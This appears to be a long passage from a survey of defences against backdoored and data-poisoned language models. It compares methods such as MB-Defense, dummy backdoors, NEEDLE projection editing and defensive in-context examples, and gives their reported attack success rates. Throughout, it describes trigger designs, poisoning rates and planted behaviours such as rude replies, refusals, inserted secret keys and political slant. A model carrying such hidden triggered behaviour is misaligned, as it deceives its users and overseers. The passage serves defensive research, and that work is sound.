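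The attack on RLHF in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) also assumes that the developer uses the same prompts for the reward model and for PPO. Otherwise the reward model might learn a preference about triggered prompts that is never used during PPO.

A defender could use the same mechanism to remove a backdoor, by including triggered prompts in training and rewarding correct answers. When the trigger is a rewritten instruction, correctness should be easy to judge, because "positive" is plainly the wrong label for a hostile review. Finding the instruction is harder. Paraphrasing the task in many ways might produce a prompt close enough to activate the backdoor, given that Raghuram and colleagues' backdoor still worked after they replaced a word of the trigger with a synonym.

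*Critical-CoT* (2026) describes a defence that puts triggers directly into the preference data. DPO favours responses that point out the trigger and ignore it when a prompt contains one. It favours the normal answer over a false alarm when the prompt is clean, so that the model doesn't learn to flag every prompt. Supervised training on how to respond to a detected backdoor comes before DPO, so a low final ASR could not be attributed to DPO alone.

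Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, tested the harder case in which the defender does not know the trigger. They trained five backdoored models with DPO to prefer harmless responses to harmful ones, for 1,024 updates on batches of 16. In some runs they added proxy triggers, which approximate the real one. With or without the proxies, DPO helped little or not at all, and in one model it strengthened the backdoor.

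This result conflicts with the near-complete success of DPO in Sanderson and colleagues' experiment, although both used preferences for harmless responses. The models and triggers differed, and no experiment has isolated the reason. This result also suggests that an approximate trigger may not be close enough to the real one. Sheshadri and colleagues note that adversarial training, which uses prompts chosen to provoke bad behaviour, had also often failed on Hubinger and colleagues' backdoored model. DPO became much more effective on all five of Sheshadri and colleagues' own models when they also disturbed the models' internal calculations, which does not require guessing any words.

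## Training designed to remove an unknown backdoor

Ordinary training often leaves a backdoor in place because nothing in the data contradicts it. Several methods try to remove the backdoor without finding its trigger. They rely on the backdoor sharing internal mechanisms with something the defender can train on, either the ordinary task or a second backdoor the defender has planted.

### Forgetting with random labels

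Xu and colleagues tested SEAM, a 2022 method in which the defender trains the poisoned model on randomly labeled examples so that it forgets what it has learned, including the backdoor. SEAM lowered the ASR of the induced instruction far more than ONION or RAP did, but it also lowered clean accuracy so much that Xu and colleagues consider it less practical. They plot both drops without giving the values.

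A model that guessed between "positive" and "negative" would have an ASR of about 50% on SST-2, roughly half the original 99.31%, so guessing alone would explain part of the fall in ASR. Training on correct labels afterwards might restore the model's ability to do the task, but Xu and colleagues do not make clear whether they did this.

A model can forget the task without forgetting the trigger. In the two-weight classifier, random labels on reviews without the trigger would push *a* towards 0 but leave *b* at 5. A hostile review with the trigger would then score 5 instead of 3, making the backdoor more reliable. With trigger-free data, SEAM can work only if the trigger depends on some of the same weights as the ordinary task.

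### Planting a second backdoor

In MB-Defense, Kim and Lee use backdoors of the defender's own instead of the ordinary task. "MB" stands for merging and breaking, the two stages of the method:

1. **Merging.** Before instruction tuning, the defender chooses four nonsense triggers, "mn", "bb", "pt" and "mt", and pairs each with its own string of random words, such as "Bitter climb window scatter hum softly iron". For each trigger, the defender alters 1% of the training examples so that the instruction contains the trigger and the response is the random words. Training then proceeds as usual, and the model learns the attacker's backdoor alongside the defender's four.
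2. **Breaking.** The defender takes 128 clean examples, few enough to check by hand, and inserts each of the four triggers into their instructions. Further training teaches the model to give the normal response anyway.

The second stage minimises the following loss, averaged over the examples:

loss = CE(*x*, *y*) − λ*R*

*R* = log σ(π(*y*|*x*_d) / π(*y*_d|*x*_d))

*x* is a clean instruction and *y* is its correct response. *x*_d is the same instruction with a defensive trigger, and *y*_d is the random words. CE is the usual training error, which preserves the model's ability to follow instructions. The second term, weighted by λ = 0.1, rewards the model for preferring the correct response when the trigger is present.

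Suppose the model gives the random words a probability of 0.9 and the correct response 0.1. The ratio is 0.11, σ turns this into 0.53, and *R* is −0.64. If training reverses the two probabilities, the ratio is 9 and this part of the loss falls almost to 0.

The attacker's trigger appears nowhere in the formula. The method works only if breaking the defender's backdoors also breaks the attacker's.

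Kim and Lee tested this on four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, after poisoning 20% of the Alpaca data. Two attacks inserted a trigger, either "cf" or the sentence "I watched this 3D movie." The other two rewrote the whole request, one with an unusual sentence structure and one in GPT-4o's own style. Each attack had one version that made the model reply rudely and another that made it refuse. GPT-4o judged the answers to 218 instructions. These are the results for rude replies on the two larger models:

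| Model | Trigger | ASR, poisoned | ASR, clean fine-tuning | ASR, MB-Defense | Clean accuracy, poisoned | Clean accuracy, MB-Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | "cf" | 83.5% | 80.3% | 0.9% | 54.6% | 54.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | Fixed sentence | 96.3% | 91.3% | 0.5% | 50.9% | 54.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | Unusual syntax | 96.3% | 94.5% | 0.0% | 56.9% | 53.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | GPT-4o's style | 83.5% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 42.2% | 51.4% |
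| Qwen3 8B | "cf" | 48.6% | 30.7% | 0.5% | 84.9% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | Fixed sentence | 82.1% | 69.3% | 0.0% | 80.7% | 78.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | Unusual syntax | 87.6% | 79.8% | 0.0% | 83.5% | 78.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | GPT-4o's style | 60.6% | 7.3% | 0.0% | 78.0% | 76.6% |

Clean fine-tuning used the same 128 clean examples without the triggers. Unpoisoned models replied rudely to at most 1.4% of the triggered instructions, so MB-Defense removed almost all of the effect. The attack success rate after MB-Defense was at most 3.7% in all 32 combinations of model, trigger and behaviour.

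In one case, MB-Defense lowered the refusal rate too far. An unpoisoned Llama 2 7B refused 33.0% of the requests with unusual syntax, but the poisoned model refused only 1.8% after MB-Defense. Rewriting a request in this syntax can destroy its meaning. In Kim and Lee's example, a question about a car's average speed becomes a statement that "it's an average per hour", and a model might well be right to reply that it cannot answer. The defended model may have learned to answer such requests anyway.

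The defence also leaves the model less accurate. An unpoisoned Qwen3 8B answered 90.4% of ordinary instructions correctly, compared with 76.6% to 81.2% after MB-Defense. Poisoning had caused much of this loss, but clean fine-tuning recovered more of it than MB-Defense did, reaching 79.4% to 87.2%. The exact loss is uncertain because three of the four accuracy figures for the defended Qwen3 8B are identical to those for the refusal backdoors, which looks like a copying error.

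MB-Defense also requires control of the original instruction tuning, so someone who downloads a finished model cannot use it in this form. The tests of MB-Defense used a poisoning rate of 20%, far above the 1% that sufficed for Xu and colleagues and for Yan and colleagues. Kim and Lee chose 20% because at 10%, the trigger "cf" reached an ASR of only 12.8% on Qwen3 8B. Their results therefore don't show how the method would handle a backdoor planted with a few dozen examples.

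### How the defence can backfire

The number of defensive triggers is critical. Kim and Lee varied it on Qwen3 1.7B, again with rude replies as the target. The table shows the ASR of the attacker's trigger.

| Attacker's trigger | No defence | 1 defensive trigger | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cf" | 7.3% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 78.9% |
| Fixed sentence | 95.9% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 97.2% |
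| Unusual syntax | 43.6% | 99.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4o's style | 94.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 38.5% |

With six defensive triggers, the ASR of "cf" was more than ten times as high as with no defence. Kim and Lee suggest that the model had learned a general rule that anything odd in the input calls for a special response. A single defensive trigger also more than doubled the ASR of the unusual syntax.

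A defender who doesn't know the attacker's trigger would not see this happen. Clean accuracy gives some warning, since it fell from 75.7–79.4% with four triggers to 64.7–68.8% with six. But accuracy was also fairly low with one trigger, which stopped three of the four attacks.

On Llama 2 7B, altering 0.1% of the data per defensive trigger instead of 1% left the ASR of the unusual syntax at 83.0%, and altering 0.5% left it at 36.9%. Kim and Lee also tried ordinary sentences such as "The cat is chasing the mouse." in place of the random words. When the attacker's target was rude replies, this left an ASR of up to 80.3% and cut clean accuracy to between 22.0% and 35.3%. They think penalising normal sentences also suppresses the model's normal writing. The ASR was less sensitive to the weight λ, staying at or below 7.1% for all values tried from 0.01 to 1.

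### Planting a backdoor in a finished model

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Collapse*, adapted the idea for people who download a model that someone else may have poisoned. Their method, Locphylax, plants two new triggers that lead to the same harmless reply. In their worked example, the triggers are "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi", and the reply is "What can I say". An additional loss pulls the two triggers together inside the model:

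total loss = L_inj + α × L_cluster

L_inj is the usual training error on clean examples and on examples with the new triggers. L_cluster measures how far the final layer's activations (the numbers it computes for each input) lie from the centres of their own trigger's group and the other trigger's group. The factor α brings the two losses to the same order of magnitude. For example, if they start at 2 and 300, α is 0.01.

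Lin and colleagues report that the new backdoors partly overwrite the old one, so the attacker's trigger also begins to produce "What can I say". The defender then trains the model to answer correctly when the new triggers are present, which should also correct its response to the attacker's trigger.

On SST-2, with triggers made of a word, a sentence or a paragraph, Locphylax reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) from 95.60% to 5.88% in Mistral 7B, from 94.98% to 2.92% in Llama 3 8B and from 99.33% to 4.42% in Qwen2.5 7B. The average ASR after Locphylax was 4.41% across the three models. Clean fine-tuning left average ASRs of 41.47%, 90.29% and 89.58%, respectively. Average clean accuracy rose slightly in all three models with Locphylax.

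In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) use a single planted trigger and no special loss. The defender doesn't know the attacker's trigger but must know what the attacker wants the model to do. If the attacker wants it to answer harmful requests, the defender first adds "BadMagic" to 200 harmful requests and trains the model to answer them. To preserve the model's normal refusals, the defender also trains it in this stage to refuse 200 harmful requests without the trigger. The defender then trains the model to refuse harmful requests that contain "BadMagic". Both stages together took less than nine minutes on one graphics processor.

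The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. ASR is the share of 99 harmful requests, each with the attacker's trigger, that the model did not refuse.

| Attacker's trigger | Poisoned model | Fine-tuned on refusals only | Dummy backdoor planted and removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.84% | 57.58% | 1.01% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.93% | 87.88% | 7.07% |
| Unusual syntax | 77.78% | 24.24% | 2.02% |

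GPT-4o's ratings of the model's general helpfulness rose slightly in all three cases. In Mistral 7B, the ASR fell to 1.01% or less, but the ratings also fell, from about 4.6 to 4.1 out of 10. When the defender added the dummy examples during the original training instead, the method removed three unknown backdoors at once, leaving ASRs of no more than 4.04%. It also removed single backdoors from Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

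However, the results for writing styles need a clean baseline. Iwahana and colleagues also tried biblical style as the dummy trigger. Before they planted it, a Llama model poisoned only with the random string already failed to refuse 85.86% of harmful requests in that style. As with Shen and colleagues' style triggers, much of the 92.93% for Shakespearean style may therefore come from rewriting the requests in that style rather than from the backdoor. If so, the defence corrected a more general weakness.

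The experiments also don't show how much planting the second backdoor contributes. Iwahana and colleagues compared their method with training on refusals to ordinary harmful requests. They did not compare it with training on refusals to requests containing "BadMagic" in a model where that backdoor had not been planted. That comparison would show whether the model needs a second backdoor or just practice at ignoring strange text.

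### Evidence for a shared representation

All three planting methods depend on the hypothesis that different backdoors use a common representation inside the model. Kim and Lee and Iwahana and colleagues test it by measuring how a trigger *t* shifts a layer's activations *h* for a prompt *x*:

shift(*x*, *t*) = *h*(*x* with *t*) − *h*(*x*)

Iwahana and colleagues averaged the shift over 50 prompts for each trigger and compared the averages for two triggers by cosine similarity, which is 1 for shifts in the same direction and 0 for shifts at right angles. In the middle and later layers, two triggers of the same type, such as two writing styles, had a similarity of 0.8 to 1.0. Triggers of different types still had a similarity of 0.6 to 0.8.

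The shifts may be similar simply because both triggers lead to similar answers, and a model about to write similar text will be in a similar state. Iwahana and colleagues checked this in two ways. On four prompts where the two triggers produced quite different answers, the shifts were still similar. They also tested an optimised string that overcomes refusals without any backdoor. On 16 prompts where this string produced nearly the same answers as the triggers, the two backdoors' shifts resembled each other more than either resembled the string's. Both checks support the hypothesis, but they used very few prompts.

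Kim and Lee measure the overlap differently. They find the two main directions of the attacker's shifts in Llama 2 7B and calculate what share of the defensive triggers' shift lies along them, then swap the two and repeat the calculation. The average share was 25.4% for rude replies and 36.8% for refusals, whereas random directions would give no more than about 0.1%.

Random directions are an easy comparison to beat, though. Kim and Lee also replaced the attacker's trigger with harmless text that no one had trained the model to react to. The table shows how much of each shift lay along the attacker's directions when the attack produced rude replies.

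| Attacker's trigger | Defensive triggers | Harmless change | What the harmless change was |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cf" | 42.6% | 46.5% | "zxfv" instead of "cf" |
| Fixed sentence | 24.0% | 26.1% | "David loves soccer." |
| Unusual syntax | 29.2% | 16.2% | An ordinary paraphrase |
| GPT-4o's style | 22.4% | 17.2% | An ordinary paraphrase |

For the two inserted triggers, the overlap is no evidence of a shared backdoor, because any odd insertion moved the model about as far in the same direction. The evidence is better for rewritten requests, where the defensive triggers overlapped more than a paraphrase did. With refusal as the target, the defensive triggers overlapped more than the controls did for all four attacks, but only by about three points for the two insertions.

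Lin and colleagues' evidence is mainly visual. They plot the final layer's activations on a two-dimensional map, where inputs with the old trigger lie close to those with the new ones. The pattern is much less clear at layer 17. They attribute the clustering to the overwriting, which makes all the triggers produce similar replies. If this is right, the map may show little more than the similarity of those replies.

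All these measurements come from models that already contain the defender's backdoors. Backdoors might share a mechanism from the start, or planting the second backdoor might create the overlap. The distinction hardly matters to a defender as long as removing one backdoor removes the other.

It is less clear whether the trigger is gone. Kim and Lee measured how much attention Llama 2 7B gave to the trigger "cf", where attention is the weight a model gives to each part of its input. The average fell only from 0.37 to 0.28, although the ASR of the refusal backdoor fell from 87.6% to 1.8%. The model still seems to detect the trigger but no longer acts on it. Kim and Lee did not test whether later training could bring the behaviour back.

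### Where the transfer fails

Iwahana and colleagues tested the hypothesis's limits most clearly by giving the two backdoors different purposes. The attacker's trigger made the model answer harmful requests, while the dummy trigger made it begin replies to harmless requests with "You are stupid". Training to remove the dummy backdoor almost completely eliminated it, but not the attacker's.

| Model | Attacker's ASR before removal | Attacker's ASR after removal | Dummy ASR after removal |
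|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.80% | 61.62% | 1.00% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 82.83% | 48.48% | 2.00% |
| Mistral 7B | 82.83% | 83.84% | 0.50% |

The method also worked on other tasks when the dummy backdoor had the same purpose as the unknown one. One backdoor made Llama give wrong answers to mathematics problems, and removing a matching dummy backdoor raised Llama's accuracy on triggered problems from 2.0% to 70.5%.

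This seems to conflict with MB-Defense, where random words stood in for both rude replies and refusals. The type of request may explain the difference. Kim and Lee's attacks and defensive triggers all applied to ordinary Alpaca instructions. In the failed test, the dummy backdoor applied to harmless requests and the attacker's to harmful ones, so the removal data probably taught the model nothing about harmful requests. The two methods also differ in their losses and the number of planted triggers, and no experiment has tested these factors separately.

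### Editing the weights once the trigger is known

*Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) presents NEEDLE, a method that edits the model's weights directly, without further training. Someone must first identify the trigger, for instance by testing the finished model. The defender can then run prompts with and without the trigger to find the direction in which the trigger moves the model's activations.

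For example, a layer's output might consist of just two numbers, averaging (4, −3) for ordinary responses and (10, 5) for triggered ones. The difference is (6, 8), and scaling it to length 1 gives the backdoor direction *b* = (0.6, 0.8). The method also removes any part of the difference that points along the ordinary average, but here there is none.

To delete the backdoor from a layer output *w*, the defender could subtract its projection onto *b*:

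*w*′ = *w* − (*b*·*w*)*b*

If *w* = (2, 1), then *b*·*w* = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, and *w*′ = (0.8, −0.6). The new output has no component along *b*, since 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.

The problem is that *b* can overlap with the directions a model uses to refuse harmful requests. Suppose refusal corresponds to *r* = (1, 0). The edit has cut the refusal component from 2 to 0.8. When Kim and colleagues tried this simple deletion on one backdoor in Gemma 3 4B, the share of harmful responses rose by 14 percentage points. NEEDLE instead moves the output only along *u*, the part of *b* at right angles to *r*:

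*u* = *b* − (*r*·*b*)*r* = (0, 0.8)

*w*′ = *w* − [(*b*·*w*) / |*u*|²]*u* = (2, 1) − (2 / 0.64) × (0, 0.8) = (2, −1.5)

The backdoor component is again zero (0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1.5 = 0), but the refusal component is still 2. The actual method protects four refusal directions and builds the projection into the weights of layers 12 to 34, so it applies to every prompt. It also corrects small changes in refusal that build up from one layer to the next. In the Gemma test, this reduced the rise in harmful responses to about six points.

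Kim and colleagues planted backdoors in Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B that made the models insult the user, refuse to answer or insert a secret key into code. They used two different triggers for each behaviour. NEEDLE reduced the average ASR from 99.50% to 1.67% in Gemma and from 99.08% to 5.00% in Qwen3. The highest remaining ASR was 15.5%, for a backdoor that made Qwen3 refuse. Refusal is the hardest case for the method because the behaviour it has to remove resembles the one it protects. The average loss on tests of general ability was below 1%.

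The same experiments include BD-VAX, which also plants synthetic backdoors to find what they have in common and doesn't need the trigger. It left average ASRs of 37.58% and 27.75%, a much weaker result than the planting methods above achieved when their inventors tested them. However, BD-VAX uses the planted backdoors differently, to select components of the model to suppress.

A defender who knows the trigger can also use the simpler method of inserting it into ordinary prompts and training the model to answer normally. In Kim and colleagues' tests, this left average ASRs of 29.42% and 29.58%. The ASR fell to 1% or less on the eight insult and refusal backdoors, lower than NEEDLE's in seven cases, but remained between 84% and 91.5% on the four code backdoors. The training prompts came from Alpaca, which contains few programming tasks, and here too, correcting the model on one type of request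 did little for another. Adding coding prompts might have fixed this.

### Which triggers the tests included

The main experiments on these methods covered the following triggers:

| Method | Inserted words or sentences | Whole request or instruction rewritten | Subject as trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAM, tested by Xu and colleagues | No | Yes, induced instruction | No |
| MB-Defense | Yes | Yes, unusual syntax and GPT-4o's style | No |
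| Locphylax | Yes | No | No |
| Dummy backdoor | Yes | Yes, unusual syntax and Shakespearean style | No |
| NEEDLE | Yes | No | No |

Only SEAM was tested against the induced instruction, whose wording is fixed. In the rewriting attacks used to test MB-Defense and the dummy backdoor, the wording changes with every request while the style or structure stays the same. Kim and Lee came closer to a fixed instruction trigger when they put "As my personal assistant," before each request. MB-Defense cut the ASR of this phrase in Llama 2 7B from 83.5% to 0.0% for rude replies and from 89.4% to 1.4% for refusals. This is encouraging for triggers in plain language, but the attack was not clean-label.

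None of these experiments tested virtual prompt injection. A defender might adapt the dummy backdoor to it by teaching the model to be negative about an invented politician and then training that slant away. It is unknown whether this would also remove a slant against Joe Biden. Because removal failed to transfer between backdoors with different purposes, the defender would probably at least have to guess what kind of slant the attacker wanted. NEEDLE would be harder to adapt because it aims to make the model respond as if the trigger were absent, and a model cannot sensibly answer a question about Biden while ignoring him.

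## Placing clean examples in the prompt

The training methods in the last three sections require access to the model's weights, but a customer who uses a model through a company's online service can change only the prompt. Mo and colleagues propose that such customers add correctly answered examples of the task, called defensive demonstrations, to every prompt. Through in-context learning, a language model can pick up a task from a few examples without any change to its weights. The demonstrations are therefore meant to steer a poisoned model back to the task even though the trigger is still in the prompt.

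The defender needs a small pool of examples with correct answers. The defense doesn't require these examples to be free of triggers, because any phrase could be a trigger and nobody could check for them all.

### Choosing the examples

Mo and colleagues compare three ways of choosing examples:

- **Random:** the defender draws the same number of examples for each label. A five-shot prompt for SST-2 has five positive and five negative reviews.
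- **Similar:** the defender picks the examples closest in meaning to the user's input, as measured by SimCSE, a model that turns sentences into lists of numbers.
- **Self-reasoned:** ChatGPT explains the correct label for 15 examples of each class, and the defender draws at random from these explained examples.

They first tried all three on instance-level backdoors in Llama 2 7B, with 10% of the training data poisoned and five examples per label. The table shows the ASR averaged over four triggers (a rare word, a fixed sentence, biblical style and unusual syntax).

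| Dataset | No defence | Random | Similar | Self-reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 91.8% | 42.7% | 49.3% | 32.8% |
| Tweet Emotion | 59.3% | 16.5% | 15.0% | 14.7% |
| TREC | 87.9% | 11.9% | 15.1% | 3.1% |

Self-reasoned examples worked best, which Mo and colleagues attribute to the correct reasoning the examples demonstrate. However, each explanation in their printed prompt begins with the label, as in "This sentence is considered Negative because". A model that copies this format states its answer before its reason, so the benefit probably comes from the explanations in the examples, not from any reasoning the model does before answering.

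Similar examples did worse than random ones on two of the three datasets, which surprised the researchers. One of the two examples in their printed prompt for this method is a complaint that a director "bogs down in genre cliches", but its answer is "Positive". If the prompts used in the experiments contained such errors, the results are not a fair test of the method.

More examples generally lowered the ASR further. On Tweet Emotion, shuffled examples worked better than examples grouped by label. Mo and colleagues attribute this to recency bias, a model's tendency to favour a label that appears repeatedly near the end of the prompt.

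The examples hardly affected clean accuracy on SST-2 but lowered it by about seven points on TREC. A five-shot prompt for TREC's six types of question contains 30 examples, but each of the model's training prompts had only one question. When Mo and colleagues included examples in the training prompts of a model with a rare-word backdoor, its five-shot accuracy on TREC was 97.80% instead of 90.00%. They do not report that model's ASR, which matters because a model trained on prompts with examples might also have learned to follow the trigger in such prompts.

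### Results on instruction triggers

For triggers in the instruction, Mo and colleagues tested only random examples, one per label. Their printed prompt for SST-2 begins with two reviews, each followed by the question "Is the movie review positive?" and an answer. The first review praises a film's use of ambiguity and is labeled "yes", and the second calls a film conventional and is labeled "no". The user's input then contains the base64 trigger in place of an instruction, along with the review the model must classify, "This formulaic chiller will do little to boost Stallone's career." The normal question therefore appears with both examples but not with the final review.

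These are the published ASRs for Flan-T5-large, with 1% of the training data poisoned:

| Instruction trigger | SST-2, no defence | SST-2, examples | Tweet Emotion, no defence | Tweet Emotion, examples | TREC, no defence | TREC, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induced instruction | 21.05% | 14.80% | 84.35% | 10.31% | 95.51% | 0.20% |
| Biblical style | 97.04% | 19.30% | 83.42% | 17.61% | 97.35% | 0.20% |
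| Unusual syntax | 93.09% | 25.78% | 53.53% | 16.10% | 95.72% | 0.20% |
| Encoded in base64 | 95.00% | 22.13% | 98.57% | 0.37% | 89.80% | 33.37% |
| MD5 hash | 87.60% | 25.78% | 65.59% | 9.96% | 43.18% | 0.81% |
| Compressed by ChatGPT | 79.28% | 7.79% | 82.27% | 40.56% | 33.60% | 0.20% |

This is far better than ONION achieved on the same models, and unlike back-translation, the defense also works on encoded strings. Clean accuracy fell by at most 4.4 points on SST-2 and 1.6 points on the other two datasets.

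Some of the residual ASR on SST-2 is probably ordinary error. With the examples in place, the models misclassified 7% to 9% of reviews that had no trigger. If a clean model would also call 8% of the triggered negative reviews positive, the examples removed 87% of the effect of the biblical style. If a clean model would make no such errors, the examples removed 80%.

The base64 trigger's figures for Tweet Emotion and TREC have probably been swapped. The undefended base64 models have a listed clean accuracy of 97.40% on Tweet Emotion and 84.80% on TREC, while all the other undefended models scored between 82% and 86% on Tweet Emotion and between 97% and 98% on TREC. The 33.37% ASR listed for base64 on TREC, where the other five triggers fell below 1%, is therefore probably its ASR on Tweet Emotion.

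The back-translation results support the same conclusion. Their clean accuracies are in the normal order, and their ASRs for base64 are 88.99% on Tweet Emotion and 98.98% on TREC. A translator should leave base64 unchanged, so these ASRs should be close to the undefended ones, and they are if the undefended ones are swapped between the two datasets. The clean examples therefore probably cut the ASR of base64 to 0.37% on TREC and 33.37% on Tweet Emotion. If so, the ASRs of all six triggers fell below 1% on TREC.

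### The weak trigger on SST-2

Before the defence was applied, the induced instruction attack succeeded only 21.05% of the time on SST-2, far below the 99.31% that Xu and colleagues had measured, so its fall to 14.80% is weak evidence for the defence. Neither paper explains why the two initial success rates differ.

The other results narrow the possible reasons. On Tweet Emotion and TREC, the induced instruction's undefended ASR was within about four points of what Xu and colleagues found. On SST-2, the biblical and syntactic instructions were within about two points. A general difference in the model or the poisoning method would probably have affected these results too. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, since the 99.31% is an average of three runs that differed by only about a point.

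The remaining explanation is something specific to this trigger, most likely its wording, which seems to have been a request for the opposite sentiment instead of an honest opinion. In clean-label poisoning, every poisoned example would pair this request with a favourable review and a favourable answer. A model could learn to give a favourable answer whenever it sees the instruction. But it could instead learn to treat the instruction as an ordinary request for the review's sentiment, which would leave no backdoor.

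The second lesson may be easier to learn when the instruction is in plain English and mentions reviews and sentiment. If the model can't read base64, it can learn only the first lesson, which would fit the encoded version's ASR of 95.00%, though nobody has tested this explanation.

### A much larger model

Xu and colleagues also tried clean examples on their two poisoned versions of Llama 2 70B, with two examples per label.

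| Dataset | Base model, no defence | Base model, examples | Chat model, no defence | Chat model, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 96.5% | 48.6% | 76.3% | 42.2% |
| HateSpeech | 83.3% | 64.3% | 45.6% | 28.5% |
| Tweet Emotion | 84.4% | 33.6% | 72.2% | 10.4% |

The chat model on Tweet Emotion is the only clear success. On SST-2, the base model still called almost half of the negative reviews positive, although it had twice as many examples per label as Flan-T5-large and about 90 times as many parameters. A larger model evidently doesn't guarantee a better result, but the comparison is rough because Xu and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights in the 70B models and don't report clean accuracy with the examples in place.

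### Describing the input or checking the answer

In 2025, Mo and colleagues published a revised version of their paper that includes tests on Llama 3 8B. Besides random examples, they tried two techniques adapted from research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training.

With a self-generated prefix, the model describes the input in one sentence, or translates it, before doing the task. The method relies on language models' tendency to produce coherent text. For example, a model that has just written that a film is formulaic would contradict itself by calling the review positive.

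Self-refinement uses two prompts. The model answers the first as usual. The second presents this answer as a statement, such as that the sentiment of the quoted review is positive, with an instruction to evaluate the statement and correct it if necessary.

They also tested examples from other tasks, for developers who have none for the task at hand. Their pool contained three question-answer pairs from each of 28 tasks. For each input, they selected the pairs with the most similar text, then used influence functions to pick the most helpful of those. Customers of an online service cannot compute the model's gradients, so the method used a small RoBERTa model as a stand-in. *Unraveling Indirect In-Context Learning Using Influence Functions* (2025) develops this kind of selection more generally and applies it to backdoor defence, among other uses.

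The table shows the ASRs on SST-2. The induced instruction trigger is in the instruction, and the other four triggers are in the review.

| Defence | Induced instruction | Rare word | Fixed sentence | Biblical style | Unusual syntax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.00% | 99.67% | 100.00% | 98.68% | 95.18% |
| Random examples of the task | 3.18% | 57.35% | 69.41% | 32.02% | 45.29% |
| Examples of other tasks | 56.08% | 75.55% | 58.22% | 10.86% | 74.78% |
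| Description first | 4.71% | 9.65% | 64.91% | 35.53% | 24.45% |
| Translation first | 3.18% | 25.33% | 62.17% | 52.85% | 31.25% |
| Self-refinement | 1.21% | 23.36% | 30.70% | 38.38% | 28.18% |

All the methods except examples of other tasks were almost completely successful against the induced instruction. These models misclassified about 3% of reviews without a trigger, so a residual ASR of 3.18% may be ordinary error. Clean accuracy stayed at about 96% or 97%, except with examples of other tasks, which lowered it. In the model with the rare-word backdoor, it fell from 96.05% to 71.70%.

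Self-refinement may have achieved its excellent result because the second prompt left out the trigger. The printed version of that prompt quotes the review but not the original instruction, so it keeps a rare word in the review but drops a trigger in the instruction. If Mo and colleagues used the same format for the induced instruction, the model checked its answer without the trigger present, and the 1.21% error rate is not evidence that the model can resist it.

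### Why the examples help

Like the clean training data in earlier sections, the examples do not contain the trigger and so do not contradict the backdoor. They probably help by restating the task. A rewritten instruction activates the backdoor, but it also replaces the sentence that would have told the model what to do. When the instruction is an MD5 hash, the model may have only the learned shortcut to guide it. The examples show it what the question is and which answers are possible. In terms of the two-weight classifier from earlier sections, they may increase *a*, the weight of the review's content, for that one prompt and leave *b*, the weight of the trigger, unchanged.

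The Llama 3 results fit this explanation quite well. When the trigger was in the review, the defender had already supplied a clean instruction, so there was no missing task for the examples to restore. Random examples left the ASR at 32% to 69% for those triggers, compared with 3.18% for the induced instruction. With examples of other tasks, which do not restate the sentiment question, the ASR for the induced instruction was 56.08%.

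Restating the task can't be the whole explanation, though, because examples also weakened triggers in the review, and examples of other tasks worked better than film-review examples against the fixed-sentence and biblical-style triggers. Perhaps any additional text helps by making the trigger a smaller part of the prompt.

A useful control would be to put the normal question before the user's input without any solved examples. If this lowered the ASR just as much, the examples would make the prompt longer without adding any protection beyond repeating the question. This may be the case, because the prefix methods worked about as well against the induced instruction with no solved examples. But their printed prompt includes both the normal instruction and the request for a description, so the two effects are hard to separate.

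The 100% starting rate may also overstate the backdoor's effect, since Llama 3 could have been following the prompt's request for the opposite sentiment. The examples would then have overridden an ordinary request, which is useful but different from suppressing a backdoor.

### Backdoors triggered by a subject

In virtual prompt injection, the user's instruction is already correct, so there is no missing task for the examples to restate. Mo and colleagues tested the defence on Llama 2 7B models that had learned to answer negatively about Joe Biden or OpenAI. Their examples were questions about a contrasting subject, Donald Trump or DeepMind, with answers from a clean copy of Llama 2 7B. The last row gives the clean rate, which is needed to calculate the share removed.

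| Defence | Negative about Biden | Share removed | Negative about OpenAI | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.63% | – | 80.65% | – |
| One random example | 40.94% | 16% | 56.58% | 32% |
| Five random examples | 38.23% | 22% | 55.25% | 34% |
| One similar example | 40.54% | 17% | 71.50% | 12% |
| Five similar examples | 35.48% | 28% | 64.14% | 22% |
| Unpoisoned model | 1.13% | – | 5.85% | – |

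Five random examples on Biden, for instance, removed (48.63 − 38.23) / (48.63 − 1.13), or 22%, of the effect. At least 66% of the effect remained in every case, though Mo and colleagues call the reduction satisfactory.

The choice of examples may have made the Biden results worse. The examples came from the clean model's answers about Trump, 75.51% of which were negative. One printed example mentions criticism of his handling of the pandemic and his lack of empathy, which is unlikely to teach a model to be less negative about a politician. Answers about DeepMind were negative only 5.72% of the time, and random examples removed more of the slant against OpenAI than against Biden.

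Putting unbiased answers about Biden himself in the prompt would probably work better, as adding them to the training data did for Yan and colleagues. Mo and colleagues did not test this, and the defender would have to suspect that the backdoor targets Biden.

### Asking the model to avoid bias

Yan and colleagues tested a defense that needs no examples. They added the sentence "Please respond accurately to the given instruction, avoiding any potential bias." to every instruction. This had almost no effect on the slanted opinions of their poisoned Alpaca 7B. It made the unwanted line in Python code somewhat less frequent, but helped much less than filtering the training data did.

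Alpaca's limited ability to follow such requests may be part of the reason. When Yan and colleagues explicitly asked an unpoisoned Alpaca to be more negative about Biden, only 11.0% of its answers were negative, compared with 44.0% for the teacher model. A request for neutrality may not work much better.

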